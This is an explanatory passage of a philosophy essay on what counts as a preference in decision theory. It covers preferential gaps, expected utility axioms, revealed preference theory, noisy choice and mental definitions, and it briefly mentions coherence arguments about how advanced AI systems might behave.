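# What counts as a preference in decision theory: reliable choice, mental evaluation, and whether a new policy is a new preference

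## What is in dispute, and what does expected utility theory require of preferences?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires. Its central notion is preference, a relation between two options for a particular agent. Decision theorists disagree about what a preference is. Some hold that preferring an option is just reliably choosing it. Others require a wider pattern of choices, or a state of mind that underlies those choices.

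Suppose an agent could end up with A, a slightly worse version of A called A-, or B, which is very different from both. The agent prefers A to A-. It has no preference between A and B, or between A- and B, so when offered A- or B it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. Then it resolves to always take B. The dispute is over whether the agent has formed a preference for B over A-, or has kept its old preferences and changed only its policy.

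Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, requires a full ranking of options, which agents of this kind lack. Without a policy of the sort described, such an agent could swap A for B and then B for A-, ending up with something worse than it started with. If adopting the policy amounts to forming a preference, the agent avoids that loss only by moving towards a full ranking. If it does not, an agent could avoid such losses without being an expected utility maximiser. The answer matters to philosophers because they want to know what rationality demands, and also to some AI researchers, who have used the threat of such losses to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

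### Indifference and preferential gaps

Decision theorists usually start with weak preference and define the other relations in terms of it. An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when it ranks X at least as high as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the standard definitions of the other relations. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent between them (X ∼ Y) when both hold, and it has a preferential gap when neither holds. X and Y can be lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A sure thing is a lottery that yields one outcome with probability 1.

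Indifference and a gap look the same in any single choice, since the agent might pick either option in both cases. In the 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts on the forum LessWrong as EJT, tells them apart by making one option slightly better or worse and checking whether the agent still lacks a preference.

An agent that cares about money has no strict preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Adding a bill to either pot makes the agent prefer that pot, and removing one makes it prefer the other. The agent is indifferent between the original pots because every small change like this creates a strict preference. The agent may also have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it still has none when a dollar is added to the egg, it has a preferential gap between the egg and the album,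 even though it would certainly take the egg with a dollar over the egg without one.

The test works because an agent that is indifferent between the egg and the album, and prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, should also prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. One small improvement that leaves the agent undecided is therefore enough to show a gap. An improvement that does produce a preference shows much less, because adding a million dollars to the egg would produce a preference even in most cases where there is a gap. To establish indifference, every improvement, however small, would have to produce a preference.

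The statistician Leonard Savage had proposed much the same test decades earlier. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) suggested attaching an arbitrarily small bonus to one of two acts and watching whether the person's decision follows the bonus. He also saw a weakness in the test, which is that the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus for this person, and so must already know something about what the person prefers. Needing some preferences to start from seems tolerable for the egg, where the tester can first offer the egg with and without the dollar and see which one the agent takes.

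Caspar Hare (2010) calls this attitude insensitivity to mild sweetening, and notes that a person who has it may be in a state of "tortured ambivalence". Some gaps in preference surely come from ignorance, and more thought about the egg and the album might put one of them ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences calls such gaps uniquely resolvable, meaning that observation or reflection would uncover a single ranking that the agent already had. It also allows for gaps that the agent could close in several different ways, and for gaps that the agent could not close at all, as when someone cannot rank the death of a friend against the deaths of two acquaintances. Gaps can also occur when the stakes are low. Someone can prefer mint chocolate chip ice cream to mint and have no preference between pistachio and either of them, even though they know exactly how all three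 taste and don't seem to be missing any other relevant fact.

### The axioms and the theorem

A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

where the lottery L yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The numbers come from the agent's own attitude to risk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Give Cardiff the utility 1 and Amsterdam 0. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. A scale running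 from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4, would serve equally well.

All this assumes that the person evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy for this assumption to hold. Below, pX + (1−p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The traveller ranks Bangkok at least as high as Cardiff, or Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok.
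- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for any Z and any p above 0 and below 1. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam.
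- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. A nearly certain trip to Cardiff with a tiny risk of Amsterdam beats Bangkok, and Bangkok beats a nearly certain Amsterdam with a tiny chance of Cardiff.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out, people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which means accepting a small risk of death for ten dollars. Yet few people think they would risk their lives for that amount, so continuity can look unreasonable when the worst outcome is death.

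Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Such an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. An agent that violates even one axiom cannot, so a single preferential gap is enough to rule out this representation.

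The theorem concerns a preference relation and the numbers that fit it. It contains no account of what makes it true that an agent prefers X to Y, and nothing about losses or exploitation. Anyone who applies it to a person or a machine has to supply the account of preference separately, and the axioms can seem much more plausible on one account than on another. The clearest case is completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether an agent should satisfy it "turns on the meaning of preference". If preferences are judgements about which option is better, it is doubtful that everyone must have a view on whether teaching two more people to read is better than helping two more people live to sixty. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, completeness seems to follow automatically, because the agent has to choose something.

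### Why no utility function fits a gap

A utility function cannot represent the gaps in the earlier example, where A ≻ A- and the agent has a gap between B and each of the others. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal. If u(A) is greater than u(B), the agent should prefer A to B; if it is smaller, the agent should prefer B to A; if the two are equal, the agent should be indifferent.

Counting every lack of strict preference as a tie does not save the utility function. It would mean that u(A) = u(B) and u(A-) = u(B), so u(A) = u(A-). But the agent prefers A to A-, which requires u(A) to be greater than u(A-). The relabelling makes the preferences complete, but they then violate transitivity.

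The same trade-off appears in economic models. Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice*, give each decision maker two relations. One records the person's judgements about well-being and may have gaps. The other records choices and is complete by definition, because X counts as weakly preferred to Y whenever the person sometimes chooses X over Y. Their example is a drinker who always takes bundle A (4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine) over bundle B (3 cans and 10 bottles), but has no settled view about how either compares with bundle C (20 cans and 6 bottles). The drinker sometimes picks B over C, and sometimes picks C over A. Transitivity then requires B to rank at least as high as A, but the drinker never chooses B over A. Defining preference by choice therefore turns a failure of completeness into a failure of transitivity,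 and either failure rules out a utility function.

A set of utility functions can represent preferences with gaps, which a single function cannot. Suppose one function assigns 2 to A, 1 to A- and 0 to B, and another assigns 2 to A, 1 to A- and 3 to B. Say that the agent weakly prefers X to Y when X has at least as much expected utility as Y on both functions. Both functions rank A above A-, but one ranks B below them and the other ranks B above them, so there is a gap between B and each of the others. Savage considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable and guessed that the idea would prove a blind alley, though he added that only an enthusiastic attempt would settle it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok later showed, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms. An agent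 with gaps can therefore be orderly in its treatment of risk without having a single utility scale.

### Three claims about expected utility

People who argue about expected utility often conflate three claims: that rational agents ought to maximise it, that advanced agents will maximise it, and that one can describe agents' behaviour as maximising it.

The "ought" claim is about rationality. Savage interpreted his axioms mainly this way, as a means "to police my own decisions for consistency", much as one uses logic to check one's beliefs. He granted that people often depart from them. Completeness is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but doesn't require a judgement about every pair of options. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in an agent's preferences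 could be filled without breaking the other requirements. The agent with A, A- and B meets this weaker requirement, because B could be ranked above A, level with A, between A and A-, level with A-, or below A-. A settled preference for B over A- would rule out the last two rankings and leave the comparison of B with A open.

Whether advanced agents will maximise expected utility is a separate question from whether they ought to. Ranking every possible trade might take too much computation for even a capable system, as one commenter on Thornley's post suggested. Or training might produce complete preferences even if rationality does not require them. According to coherence arguments, agents are liable to losses unless they satisfy the axioms. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that these arguments do not show that advanced AI systems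 must satisfy the axioms, though they do suggest some pressure in that direction. Thornley is more sceptical. He argues that no theorem shows that agents are liable to such losses if they cannot be represented as maximising expected utility, and that the informal arguments for this link depend on doubtful assumptions.

The claim about description is by far the easiest to make true, so it supports very little. Maurice Allais's puzzle about lotteries shows why. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, with nothing otherwise. No utility function over amounts of money fits both preferences. After cancelling what the options share, the first requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires it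 to be smaller. The conflict disappears if we describe the unlucky result in the first choice as "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure", because that is a different outcome with its own utility. But if we may always redescribe outcomes in this way, no behaviour can count as evidence against the theory or as a failure to meet its standard.

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so it matters only whether their behaviour fits some utility function. Thornley replied with an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla again. If the objects of its preferences are flavours, it is wasting money and we might expect it to change. If they are whole sequences of trades, it may be getting just what it wants. An observer who leaves the objects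 of preference open can fit a utility function to the agent but cannot predict what it will do next. The reply seems right, and it means that we cannot support a claim about what advanced agents will do just by showing that some utility function fits their behaviour.

### Three kinds of definition

On the reliable-choice definition, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y. On the probability-shifting definition, an agent prefers X to Y only if it reliably chooses X over Y and, when choosing between lotteries, always shifts probability from Y to X when it can. On a mental definition, a preference is a state of mind, such as an overall comparative evaluation, that helps cause and explain the agent's choices.

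Dividing these definitions into behavioural and mental ones leaves out some of the disagreement. In the philosophy of economics, Dietrich and List (2012) draw a similar distinction between behaviourism, on which talk of preferences only redescribes what people do, and mentalism, on which preferences are as real as electrons. But the probability-shifting definition is also about behaviour, so two people who agree to look only at behaviour can still disagree about whether an agent has a preference.

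Two agents might both reliably choose B over A- but differ when choosing between a lottery with a 40% chance of B and one with a 70% chance of B, where each lottery otherwise yields A-. The first agent always takes the 70% chance of B. The second sometimes takes one lottery and sometimes the other, as an agent with a gap between B and A- might. Both agents prefer B to A- on the reliable-choice definition, but the second does not on the probability-shifting definition. An observer can detect this difference from the agents' choices alone.

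## Can preference be nothing more than reliable choice?

The reliable-choice definition arose from a problem about measuring pleasure. Economists once largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and that someone prefers X to Y when X would give them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately, so economists should confine themselves to rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who took up his idea in the 1930s still thought of a ranking as something in a person's mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, which would remove the mental ranking and with it "the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

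Economists call the resulting approach revealed preference theory. Samuelson started from restrictions on choice that an observer can check. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she should not buy pears on another day when she could afford apples. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces the theory's later development. Samuelson could not recover everything that rankings had implied about consumer demand, but Hendrik Houthakker did so in 1950 by also ruling out longer cycles (apples over pears, pears over plums, plums over apples). The programme had set out to get rid of utility, but in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices that nobody has observed.

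It is unclear how many economists still accept the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely did not follow Samuelson, who may later have changed his mind. Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes the behavioural reading as still common in economics, though most philosophers who work on decision theory think it is misguided.

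### What its defenders want from it

Savage wanted preferences to be testable. Loosely speaking, he wrote, a person prefers one act to another if they would decide on it when required to choose between the two, with no other acts available. He considered letting people report by introspection whether they had chosen haphazardly or from a definite feeling of preference, but found this "especially objectionable" and required that decisions settle the matter, at least in principle. Such a test also works on subjects that cannot answer questions, and Savage allowed that one could read his axioms as predictions about animals as well as people.

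The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in a 2008 essay, *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes their view that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in standard economics, and that a theory's content is its testable implications. Suppose a brain scan inspires a new theory of choice. On this view, if the theory predicts choices that the old one did not, economists can test it by watching what people choose, without using the scan. If it predicts no new choices, they have learned nothing that matters to economics.

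Gul and Pesendorfer also want to stay neutral about psychology. In an example that Econlib (2006) quotes, drug addicts buy drugs and other goods in a pattern that satisfies Houthakker's restriction, so some utility function fits their purchases. This doesn't show that their brains lack separate systems pulling in different directions, because a utility function that describes what someone buys implies nothing about how their brain works. Econlib finds this argument more persuasive than a general dismissal of psychology, since economists' models also contain assumptions about people's subjective probabilities, and psychologists can test those assumptions and may find them false.

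In *Rational Decisions* (2009), the game theorist Ken Binmore has a different motive. He wants a theory of rationality as uncontroversial as logic, so that philosophers cannot use it to brand other people's ethics as irrational. Making the theory fit may require describing the options carefully. For example, someone's preference between an umbrella and an ice cream will change when it starts to rain, so the theorist may have to treat an umbrella on a wet day and an umbrella on a sunny day as different options. Critics object that redescribing options in this way makes the theory tautological. Binmore replies that nothing could be better if the aim is a framework that nobody disputes. This is a good answer given that aim, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to predict what an agent will do.

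Johanna Thoma, a philosopher of economics, argues in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) that preference itself can be behavioural, even though an observer must know something about the agent's mind to work out which options the agent believes it has. The observer needs this knowledge because choice depends on belief as well as preference. Beck lists three benefits that Thoma sees in treating the mind as a black box: economics stays separate from psychology, economists can remain sceptical about particular psychological theories, and their models apply whatever process produces the choices.

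The third benefit matters most for agents unlike us. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) mentions boards of directors and families as examples of agents whose preferences economists may want to describe. A board has no single mind that could evaluate the options, but it does make choices. If the directors decide by majority vote, the board can choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, even when every director has a consistent ranking. A behavioural definition at least gives an economist a way to describe such choices, and it also applies to a computer program whose inner workings nobody understands.

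### Past choices, dispositions and frequencies

"Preference is choice" can mean at least three things. Most literally, an agent prefers X to Y if it has in fact chosen X when it could have had Y. An observer needs only good records to apply this definition. But it leaves the agent with no preference between options it has never faced together, and it gives too much weight to a single choice. Someone who takes the Fabergé egg over the wedding album on Monday would count as preferring the egg, even if they would have taken the album on Tuesday. Nishimura and Ok avoid the second problem by inferring only weak preference from a choice. On their account, X ranks at least as high as Y if an observer has ever seen the agent choose X over Y, so a person who has chosen each over the other ranks them equally. They then add a separate relation for the rankings the agent is sure of, which they admit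 is unobservable.

Savage treated preference as a disposition, namely what a person would decide on if they had to decide. Gul and Pesendorfer also write about what an individual would choose "given the opportunity". An agent can have such a disposition toward pairs of options they have never faced, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. But "what the agent would choose" suggests a single answer. Someone torn between the egg and the album may not have one, or their choice may depend on which they happened to look at last.

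The observer can avoid that assumption by asking how often the agent would choose X over Y if it faced the same choice many times under the same conditions. The conditions must be the same because someone who always drinks coffee in the morning and tea at night is not choosing at random. The reliable-choice definition, which Thornley uses, relies on this kind of disposition. On his version, an agent lacks a preference between X and Y if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y, a pattern called stochastic choice.

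Thornley grants that people use the word "preference" in many ways, and he offers this definition as shorthand. His main reason for treating stochastic choice as a lack of preference is that an agent with a preference would reliably choose the option it preferred. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on the word, because he is interested in how agents behave, including artificial agents that people might train to choose stochastically. So a critic who objects that "preference" ordinarily means something else still needs to show that some conclusion depends on a richer meaning than the definition supplies.

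### Does completeness come free?

On a behavioural definition, completeness can seem to follow because an agent has to choose something. Even hesitating until the offer expires is a kind of choice, and each choice seems to show that the agent ranks the option it took at least as high as the other.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call it "almost a truism" that preferences are complete when choices reveal them. They add in a footnote that the completeness axiom is not quite empty, because it requires the agent to make the same choices under the same conditions. Refuting it takes repeated choices, since any single choice is compatible with some ranking.

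If preference is reliable choice, that footnote is enough to defeat the argument. An agent offered the egg and the album a hundred times must choose each time, but it prefers one to the other only if it chooses that one close to a hundred times. It might take the egg 55 times, in which case it has no preference and may have a gap.

A defender of completeness could weaken the requirement so that a single choice of X over Y is enough for weak preference. Completeness then follows automatically, but transitivity can fail, as it did for the drinker choosing between beer and wine.

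Gilboa and colleagues think the need to choose still matters. Their example is an official who has to settle a country's environmental policy. She may have well-supported views about some pairs of policies and none about others, yet "eventually, a decision will be made", and a theory that covers only the well-supported views leaves out some of what she will do. They therefore give her two relations. One covers preferences that she could convince any reasonable person to share, given her goals, and it can have gaps. The other covers decisions that nobody could convince her were wrong, and they expect it to be complete. This seems a sensible way to model the official, but they also in effect admit that a decision she makes because she has to is different from a view that one policy is better.

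### Telling a gap from indifference by choices alone

An observer can tell a gap from indifference by looking at repeated choices, though not from any single choice. So the fact that a single choice can't distinguish them doesn't show that only a mind can have a gap. Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A, with A- and B as before. Suppose an observer offers two agents each of the pairs below a hundred times, with these invented results.

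| Options offered | Indifferent agent | Agent with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | A+ 100 times | A+ 100 times |
| A or A- | A 100 times | A 100 times |
| A or B | A 50 times | A 55 times |
| A+ or B | A+ 100 times | A+ 60 times |
| A- or B | A- never | A- 50 times |

The observer first checks that, by each agent's own standards, A+ is better than A and A- is worse. Both agents always choose A+ over A, and A over A-.

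Neither agent chooses reliably between A and B, so neither has a preference between them. An indifferent agent might take A 70 times out of 100 because A is usually nearer, so the exact numbers don't matter much here.

When the observer then improves A to A+, the indifferent agent takes A+ every time, while the other agent still takes B in 40 choices out of 100. The other agent therefore has a preferential gap between A and B. The last row confirms this, because when the observer makes A slightly worse, the indifferent agent always takes B and the other still takes each option some of the time. The observer can tell the agents apart by their choices alone, without asking either what it thinks of B.

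The economist Truman Bewley argues that choice cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability. He does not object to gaps in preference, and his *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002) develops a theory of choice without completeness. But in his view, someone who chooses X over Y will either accept a small bribe to reverse the choice, which means they were more or less indifferent, or refuse it, which means they preferred X, so neither response would indicate incomparability.

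The argument is sound for a person who faces the choice once, but it assumes a settled answer to whether they would accept the bribe. The agent in the right-hand column has no settled answer. Improving A works like a bribe to take A, and the agent accepts it only sometimes. Making A worse works like a bribe to take B, and the agent accepts that only sometimes too, so it fits neither of Bewley's two cases.

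### Noisy choice

Thornley treated stochastic choice as a lack of preference on the grounds that an agent with a preference would choose reliably. That is not true of an agent that makes mistakes. Savage compared departures from his axioms to slips in logic, which we attribute to accident or subconscious motives without concluding that the person has no consistent beliefs. Perhaps an agent that takes A on some occasions and B on others has a preference but sometimes fails to act on it.

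Economists describe such agents with random utility models. The agent has one utility function, but a random error disturbs each utility whenever it chooses. In a common version, the probability that it chooses X over Y is

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(X) − u(Y)))

The probability of choosing X is one half when the utilities are equal, and it approaches 1 as X's utility advantage grows. Suppose u(A+) = 3, u(B) = 1 and u(A) = 0. The agent chooses A+ over A about 95% of the time, A+ over B about 88%, and B over A about 73%. If "reliably" means at least 95% of the time, the agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. The agent therefore has a gap by the test in the table, even though a single utility function ranks all three options.

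So the reliable-choice definition can count noise as gaps, at least for an observer who checks only whether each frequency passes a threshold. The behaviourist can reply that the observer should also check whether the frequencies are consistent with one another. In this model, the odds of A+ over B equal the odds of A+ over A times the odds of A over B. The noisy agent passes this check, since 20 times 0.37 is about 7.4, which corresponds to 88%. The agent with a gap in the table fails it. It took A+ over A every time, so the odds there are presumably 99 to 1 or better, and it took A over B 55 times to 45. Multiplying these odds implies that it should take A+ over B about 99 times in a hundred. It did so only 60 times, so its choices do not come from one utility function with this kind of noise.

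A stronger version of the objection assumes that noise affects similar options equally. Someone who misjudges how much they like a Fabergé egg will misjudge the egg with a dollar and the egg without it by the same amount, so they will still take the dollar every time. An agent might draw one of four complete rankings at random before each choice. All four rank A+ above A and A above A-, but B's position varies. B comes last with probability 50%, between A- and A with probability 5%, between A and A+ with probability 5%, and first with probability 40%. The agent therefore chooses A- over B 50% of the time, A over B 55% of the time, and A+ over B 60% of the time. Its preferences are complete at every moment, yet it chooses with the same frequencies as the agent with a gap.

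Further choices would sometimes distinguish the two. If a ranking lasts for an hour before the agent draws another, its choices within that hour will be consistent, whereas an agent with a gap might take A- over B and then B over A+ a minute later. Giving the agent time to reconsider could also help. Savage reports that when he finds a cycle among his own preferences, he has no difficulty reversing one of them. An agent that has merely slipped should likewise tend to swap back when it gets the chance, and an observer can see that choice.

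But suppose the agent draws a new ranking for every choice and never corrects itself. Then no pattern of choices will distinguish it from an agent with a gap in its preferences, and the behaviourist has to say that the two do not differ. This concession may matter less than it seems to, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns one preference relation that covers all of an agent's options. A ranking that lasts for only one choice does not give the agent such a relation, so calling its preferences complete would not make it an expected utility maximiser in any useful sense.

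### Habit and default

Noise makes an agent with a preference look as if it lacks one. Conversely, habits and defaults may lead an agent to reliably choose an option it does not prefer.

In Bewley's theory, people can choose reliably without having a preference. He drops completeness and adds an assumption, which he calls inertia, that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. Suppose an investor is unsure whether a share will pay $100 or nothing, and thinks any probability of a payout from 40% to 60% is reasonable. On Bewley's account, she prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher on every probability she takes seriously. She will therefore buy the share for less than $40 and sell it for more than $60. At a price of $50, she has no preference between the share and the money, so by inertia she reliably keeps whichever she starts with.

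People behave rather like this. The most someone will pay for an object is often less than the least they would accept to go without it. ISERP's *Incomplete Preferences, Stochastic Choice, And Time And Risk Preferences*, a summary of a Columbia University research project, proposes to investigate whether incomplete preferences could explain this behaviour.

An observer who only saw the investor start with cash would conclude that she prefers $50 to the share. The behaviourist's remedy is to vary the starting point, so that "a choice between the two" covers choices that start with either the cash or the share. Across all of these, the investor does not reliably choose either one. This remedy seems fair. Bewley rejects the idea that preference must be identical with choice to be testable, and most of his theory's testable predictions come from inertia.

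Experimenters cannot always swap the default. Gilboa and colleagues compare their two relations to criminal and civil law. A criminal court that cannot decide whether the defendant is guilty acquits, because the law supplies that default. A civil court has no obvious default and must rule for one side. The criminal court reliably acquits in doubtful cases, and no experimenter can make it presume guilt instead. Here the behaviourist should probably accept that the court prefers acquitting to convicting when there is doubt. This describes what the court will do quite accurately, without implying that the judges think the defendant innocent.

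Habits need a similar mix of responses. Someone who has ordered the same soup every day for ten years may do so only because it is at the top of the menu. If the café reprints the menu in a different order and they start ordering whatever is now at the top, they never reliably chose the soup under varied conditions. If they keep ordering it from any menu in any café, the reliable-choice definition counts them as preferring the soup, even if they never compared it with anything else or just got tired of deciding. More choices between the soup and other dishes would not provide a further test, so a critic who still thinks the preference is missing has to appeal to the person's mind or to different kinds of choices, such as choices between lotteries.

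Binmore distinguishes instrumental preferences, which change with circumstances, from intrinsic ones, which no relevant new circumstance would alter. He says orthodox decision theory cannot model people who choose to change their intrinsic preferences by taking up behaviour that is likely to become a habit. An agent who resolves always to take B over A- may be doing something of this kind, so the orthodox theory may be unable to settle what happens in that case.

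### Do people always do what they want?

Bewley's deepest complaint is that the behavioural definition makes rationality trivial. He thinks that economists confuse two senses of "rational". Sometimes they mean that a person does the best they can, using reason and the available information, to further their own interests and values. At other times they mean that all behaviour maximises some preference. The first claim is only that behaviour serves whatever preferences a person has, which does not imply that there is a preference behind all behaviour.

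Bewley accepts only that behaviour serves preferences where they exist. On that view, preferences explain only some of what people do. Someone with no preference between two investments may pick between them erratically, or even in a cycle, without being irrational, because those picks weren't meant to achieve a goal. But if choice defines preference, then "people always do what they want to do", even under threat of violence.

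A behaviourist can answer that "preference" in decision theory is a technical term. Beck notes that an economist can hold that preferences in economic models are only patterns of choice, and still be describing her state of mind when she tells a waiter she prefers red wine. Choices made under threat of violence are also less puzzling when considered alongside a person's other choices. A woman who hands over her purse at gunpoint prefers losing it to being shot. Her other choices, such as crossing the road to avoid a man who looks dangerous, show that she does not prefer being robbed to being left alone.

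Bewley expects some to reply instead that axioms such as transitivity give the theory content, since an agent could violate them. He answers that such a strong theory is too often false, because everyday life is full of inconsistent choices and unresolved conflicts between goals. The behaviourist's theory then seems to be either trivial or false.

But this assumes that every choice has to reveal a preference. On Thornley's version, an agent reliably chooses what it prefers by definition, but whether it has any preferences is a substantive question. A person who picks erratically between two investments has no preference between them, and Bewley would agree. Allowing such gaps in preference greatly weakens Bewley's complaint, and a behaviourist can then agree with him that preferences explain only some of what people do.

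If preferring the soup is nothing more than reliably choosing it, the preference may not explain the choice. "She chose the soup because she preferred it" sounds like "she chose it because she chooses it". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. They can hold that we explain things by bringing many of them under a single pattern. A utility function that economists infer from someone's purchases in one month, and that also fits their purchases in the next, arguably explains those purchases in this sense, without identifying their cause.

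Gul and Pesendorfer are in a weaker position than Thornley, because they define welfare as well as preference by choice. Schipper asks us to imagine a black box that selects X over Y. On Gul and Pesendorfer's view, we may conclude that whatever is inside has increased its welfare. If we then learn that the box contains a machine, we feel tricked. We could not have discovered this from the choices alone, because for any finite set of choice problems and any person's answers to them, a programmer can build a machine that reads those answers off a list.

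Schipper also proves that no general procedure can determine, for every possible machine, whether its choices satisfy a given consistent list of axioms. The proof takes an arbitrary program and builds a machine that runs it first and satisfies the axioms only if the program finishes. Deciding whether the machine satisfies the axioms would then mean deciding whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for all programs. The result is limited because it depends on machines that may never answer. If a machine always answers and there are finitely many options, an observer can check by offering it every choice.

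The black box is a problem for anyone who equates choice with welfare, but not much of one for the reliable-choice definition by itself. A behaviourist can say that the machine prefers X to Y, meaning that it would reliably choose X, and leave open whether anything is good or bad for it.

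## What do mental definitions add to choice?

If preference is a state of mind, an agent can prefer one option and choose another, or choose the same option every time without preferring it. Some philosophers who favour a mental definition describe this state as a ranking that a person holds, while others say only that it is whatever combines with belief to produce action. A definition that requires more of this state allows more cases in which an agent chooses reliably but still has gaps in its preferences.

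### Rankings that take everything into account

The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2023) defines preferences as "subjective total comparative evaluations", which is also the title of his paper. An evaluation, in his sense, is a ranking that influences choices. A preference is comparative because it ranks options against one another, whereas someone can want two things without ranking them. It is subjective because it ranks options as the person understands them, so learning something new about an option can change its rank. It is total because it is based on everything the person finds relevant to the choice. Jill might rank two holidays by how much she would enjoy them or by how much they would benefit her uncle. Either partial ranking may differ from her preference, which depends on both considerations and whatever else matters to her.

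A total ranking need not be careful. Jill's might rest partly on whim, and she might abandon it if she thought about it longer. The philosopher Erik Angner took Hausman to be claiming that people arrive at their preferences by weighing every consideration, and objected that cognitive science has refuted this. Hausman replies that his definition leaves open how people form their rankings. It also leaves open what they care about, so Abigail can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while rightly believing that the result won't affect her.

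Hausman defends the definition by looking at how economists use preferences. They assume that preferences are complete, transitive and stable, that they don't vary with context, and that people choose whatever they most prefer among the options they believe they have. Hausman thinks real preferences often violate these assumptions, but preferences must at least be the kind of thing that could satisfy them. If Jill's preferences left out her moral commitments, they would not settle what she chooses, so preferences must be total. Her choices also depend on which options she believes she has, so her preferences must combine with her beliefs to cause them.

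On a mental definition, people can have preferences about things they never get to choose. Hausman's chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who would prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. Such preferences help explain choices. People's votes depend on who they would like to win, although they choose only their own vote. A player who moves first in a game has to consider how they rank outcomes that only the other player can bring about. A behaviourist can reply that Marty would stop the hurricane if he could, but has to predict this from some knowledge of what Marty cares about, because nothing Marty actually does comes close to that choice.

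### Why choices reveal preferences only given beliefs

Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed. Vincent knows that both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. The two men make the same choice but have opposite preferences. The example comes from the philosopher Francesco Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), and Hausman uses it against revealed preference theory.

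Suppose Tony has wrongly heard that Vesuvio closed for good. He will choose Bella Napoli every week for as long as he believes this. If "a choice between the two" means a choice when both are in fact open, the reliable-choice definition implies that he prefers Bella Napoli. But when he learns the truth he will go to Vesuvio, even though his opinion of the two restaurants won't have changed. An economist who relied on his past choices to predict that one would get it wrong.

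The economist could also try to work out Tony's beliefs from his behaviour. But if Tony walks past Vesuvio, he may think it is closed or he may dislike the food there, and his behaviour alone doesn't show which. As Guala points out, an observer needs to know about preferences to infer beliefs, and about beliefs to infer preferences.

Thoma replies by describing the options as the agent sees them. Tony could choose Vesuvio, Bella Napoli or staying at home, but he believes he has only the last two options. His choice of Bella Napoli therefore shows that he prefers it to staying at home, but not how he ranks Vesuvio. The same method handles mistakes about what an option is. In a case Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado, and Thoma can say that Sam chose avocado.

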